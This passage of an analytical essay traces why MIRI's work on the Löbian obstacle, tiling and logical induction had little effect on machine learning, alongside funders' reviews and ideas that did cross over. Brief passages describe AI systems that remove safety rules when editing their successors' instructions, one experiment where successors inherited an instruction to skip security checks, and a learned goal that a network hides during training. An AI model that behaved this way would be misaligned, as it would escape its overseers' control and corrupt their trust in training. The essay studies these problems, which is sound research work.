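Self-trust may also be harder to approximate than ideal chess play. A chess program that searches six moves ahead still does part of what the ideal player does, but a logical inductor that stops early may have no self-trust at all, because its self-trust appears only in the long run. Critch's version of Löb's theorem avoids this problem because it works for fixed limits on proof length. Yet it has mainly influenced the small field of open-source game theory, so a bounded version was not enough to bring the result into machine learning.

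### What could an experiment have checked?

In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 draft, a critic asked for a plausible example of a self-modification where Löb's theorem would cause problems for an AI. A defender of the work suggested an agent that is offered $10 to kill itself. If the agent cannot establish that its future actions will be good, it has no reason to value its survival. The critic objected that this could happen only to an agent that relies on proofs. The defender agreed that real agents would probably not use logic so naively, but replied that nobody had shown how self-trust would work for agents that reason differently.

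The critic also argued that evolution had produced people, who seem able to get past any such obstacle without having solved it in theory, so the ordinary development of AI might produce systems that can too. The defender replied that the same argument would have counted against inventing formal logic, since people reasoned well before they had it. This reply gives a good reason to study self-trust, but it does not show that engineers will fail without the theory. Yudkowsky himself valued the Löbian obstacle as a precise example of standard methods going wrong, which gave researchers somewhere to start. He did not claim that it would cause a disaster.

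Dewey later pressed Soares on the same point, asking which specific failure an advanced AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer but later thought this was a mistake, because MIRI mostly chose its problems to improve basic understanding, which it expected to help with many failures at once, rather than to prevent particular failures.

Soares used the programming language C to show how small early choices can matter. Its designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start, and decades later this choice was still a major source of security flaws. A programmer could have demonstrated the danger at the time with a short program that read past the end of a text, but nobody could produce a comparable demonstration of the Löbian obstacle in a machine learning system.

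Most of the results would also be hard to test in principle:

- The Löbian obstacle implies that A1 will refuse to build its child. A programmer could build A1 and watch it refuse, but the theorem already settles what it will do, so this would only test the programming.
- A logical inductor will eventually trust its later beliefs. No experiment of finite length could refute this, because the theorem sets no deadline.
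- The tiling theorems of 2025 imply that an agent which satisfies their assumptions has no reason to modify itself. If a trained model did modify itself, we could conclude only that it did not satisfy all of them.

Researchers could still measure something close to tiling by letting a model edit the instructions its later versions will follow and counting how often it removes a safety rule. The Hyperagents experiment, where later versions inherited an instruction to skip security checks, shows that such changes can last. But the tiling papers don't predict how often this would happen in trained models, so the result neither supports nor contradicts them.

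### Ordinary reasoning and a billion changes

The fullest debate about whether the obstacle matters beyond formal proof took place online in 2013. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in machine learning and program verification, argued against Fallenstein. He noted that people predict themselves and one another fairly reliably without running into Löb's theorem. He also thought a self-improving AI could choose new code that is easy to verify. For example, it could do the following:

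1. It divides all the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups.
2. It lists every group that could follow each group under the new code. When in doubt, it includes the transition.
3. It checks every route through the list.

If no route for an insulin pump leads to the group "dose above the safe maximum", the new code is safe. The AI might reject some safe code because its list includes transitions that can't happen, but it will never approve unsafe code as long as the list is complete.

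Fallenstein replied that this works for one program whose details the AI understands. But the first AI cannot check the millionth AI in its line of successors this way, because much smarter AIs will have designed it. The first AI needs a general argument, which runs into Löb's theorem.

Fallenstein then imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent by making billions of mostly small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to ruin itself or to realise that it could not be sure enough of most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew for it to become sure enough.

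The numbers support part of this argument. If the emulation makes a billion changes and accepts a total risk of 1 per cent, it can accept a risk of only one in 100 billion for each change. Informal judgement is nowhere near that reliable, but tests can be. By Lu's rule for comparing two versions, about 200 new tasks are enough if the new version has an average advantage of 0.5. If the advantage is 0.01, which is more realistic for a small change, the emulation needs about 500,000.

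Those figures assume that the tests resemble the situations the emulation will face later, which becomes harder to ensure as the emulation changes. A proof that rests on assumptions about the world has a similar weakness. So the thought experiment is a good reason not to rely on ordinary judgement, but a weaker reason to think that only proofs can replace it.

Steinhardt thought there was probably some safe form of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to formal logic, and Fallenstein thought this unlikely. That was Fallenstein's description of their disagreement, and Steinhardt accepted it with some reservations. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem.

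In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's advisers wrote that the Löbian obstacle was probably not a problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability as people do. Soares agreed with most of the adviser's comments. In 2024 Demski said he had lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities seemed strong enough.

A designer might also avoid the problem by keeping one part of the system fixed. A participant in the 2013 debate imagined a robot arm in a box with baking equipment and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also edit its own code if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would have to reject a faster method of sorting a list. It would not, because the same module will still check every later plan.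 The module has to judge a successor's trustworthiness only when an edit would replace or bypass the module.

A reader of Demski's 2024 post on tiling similarly suggested that researchers could assume a fixed top level and let everything below it become very powerful. Demski replied that if we do not know what algorithm a system has learned, we cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. Such agents might get around the fixed top level.

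Most of machine learning already works with a fixed top level. Taylor illustrated this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers understood how it searched through moves, played against itself and adjusted its network to reduce errors, but not the reasoning that the network learned. Training changed the network, but the designers controlled the training method. Developers who work this way rarely have to ask whether a system can approve a successor that will set its own standards.

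The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that rely on proofs, which helps explain why people building machine learning systems could ignore it. It cannot explain why the whole programme had so little effect, because logical inductors and reflective oracles use probabilities, and machine learning has made hardly any more use of them.

### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

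Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They thought an intelligent graduate student might have produced all five results in one to three years without supervision. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

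These reviews are weak evidence about tiling and reflective oracles. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, and only Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was about self-reference. MIRI had also submitted the 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem, but Open Philanthropy did not review it because it did not meet other criteria. Soares had given two of the logical uncertainty papers only 8 and 20 per cent chances of being considered good on their own by outside reviewers. MIRI valued these two papers because their methods were hard to combine, and work on that conflict led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers did not see.

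In an online discussion, a critic told Soares that MIRI could hardly have had a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. The critic argued that if MIRI could not convince Dewey in 100 hours, its research was probably on the wrong track. Soares admitted that he had communicated badly. Dewey's summary of what he had learned, written halfway through the process, contained many misunderstandings.

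In his 2017 assessment, Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build safe AI, if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he found other approaches more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

Dewey also considered whether AI researchers had ignored the theory for social reasons. He believed such reasons explained why few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy. But AI researchers had become interested in other topics from MIRI, including corrigibility, so the institute's reputation and style cannot fully explain why they neglected its work on reasoning.

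### Money, people and changes of plan

After the review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and planned to double its research team. Soares reported in MIRI's appeal to donors that MIRI was still short of money at the end of the year, although late donations had made up a $160,000 shortfall in its fundraiser.

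Open Philanthropy soon gave MIRI more money. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, but now thought there was a better case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years.

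The influence of MIRI's theory after 2017 is a poor test of whether lack of money had been the main problem, because MIRI was also changing what it worked on. In May 2016 it had added a research agenda on machine learning, although Open Philanthropy noted that only one recent hire, Taylor, had much hands-on experience in that field. MIRI then turned to new research that it did not publish by default, and outsiders could not build on the unpublished work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes working on some of this research and managing grants for people to study machine learning for three months.

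In 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024 it was prioritising policy and public communication over technical research, and Demski left that year. In the autumn he offered to supervise a project on tiling at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He had no funding for it and asked readers for small regular donations. He knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it. He thought this was partly because many people expected advanced AI soon, while tiling was still far from giving practical advice.

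A few more people were involved by 2026. Demski was mentoring researchers at MATS and working with Berns on trust between logical inductors. Wyeth, Hutter and the group around Meulemans had extended the theory of reflective oracles in 2025, so people outside MIRI were now doing part of the research.

Lack of contact with machine learning does not explain much either. MIRI's February 2017 newsletter named Leike, then at Google DeepMind, as a research adviser and described Christiano as a researcher at OpenAI. Both had helped develop the theory of reflective oracles, so two leading laboratories employed people who understood it well, but these researchers mostly chose to work on other things.

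### Two ideas that crossed over

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues published a method for training AI systems from human preferences. It works as follows:

1. An agent tries out different behaviour, for example in a simulated world.
2. A person watches two short clips of the agent and chooses the better one.
3. A network learns to predict a reward for each moment, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
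4. The agent trains to increase the predicted reward, and the process repeats.

If the two clips have predicted totals R₁ and R₂, the method assumes that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network's predicted rewards to make the person's choices as probable as possible. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train language models to follow instructions.

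The learned reward in this method corresponds to the goal G, and the method runs on ordinary hardware. Researchers could see at once whether it worked. It depends on people being able to judge what they see, so it does not solve the problem of trusting a more capable successor, but it gave developers something useful before they had to solve that problem.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues including Garrabrant, reached machine learning researchers without offering such a method. It argued that training may produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the developers trained it for. A network that understood its situation might behave well during training so that it could pursue its own goal later.

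The paper offered no experiment, but others soon found ways to test part of its argument. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to do something other than collect coins, but the two looked the same during training. The experimenters could infer the difference from the agent's behaviour, without finding a goal written inside the network.

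Machine learning researchers could therefore connect both ideas to systems they were already training. Tiling had no such connection, which also made it hard to test. The response to *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that the lack of a connection to existing systems mattered more than the absence of experiments, since researchers who could see how the paper's ideas applied to their networks then designed experiments themselves.

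Garrabrant was first author on the logical induction paper and also co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Logical induction does not depend on agents that act only on proofs, it won praise from a leading machine learning researcher, and it helped MIRI get a much larger grant in 2017 than in 2016. It has still had little effect on how people build or test networks, so money, reputation and the limits of proof-based agents cannot be the main explanation. Better candidates are that its algorithm is impractical and that nothing in a trained network clearly corresponds to it, though this case does not show which mattered more.

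Three cases are too few to settle this, especially as two of them were chosen because they succeeded. Timing may also have mattered a great deal. The work on learning from preferences in 2017 and on learned goals in 2019 concerned systems that laboratories were already training. Tiling concerns systems that approve their own successors, and hardly any existed at the time. If developers build more such systems and start using the theory, bad timing will look like the better explanation. If they build them but still rely only on tests, the mismatch between the formalism and trained networks will look more important.
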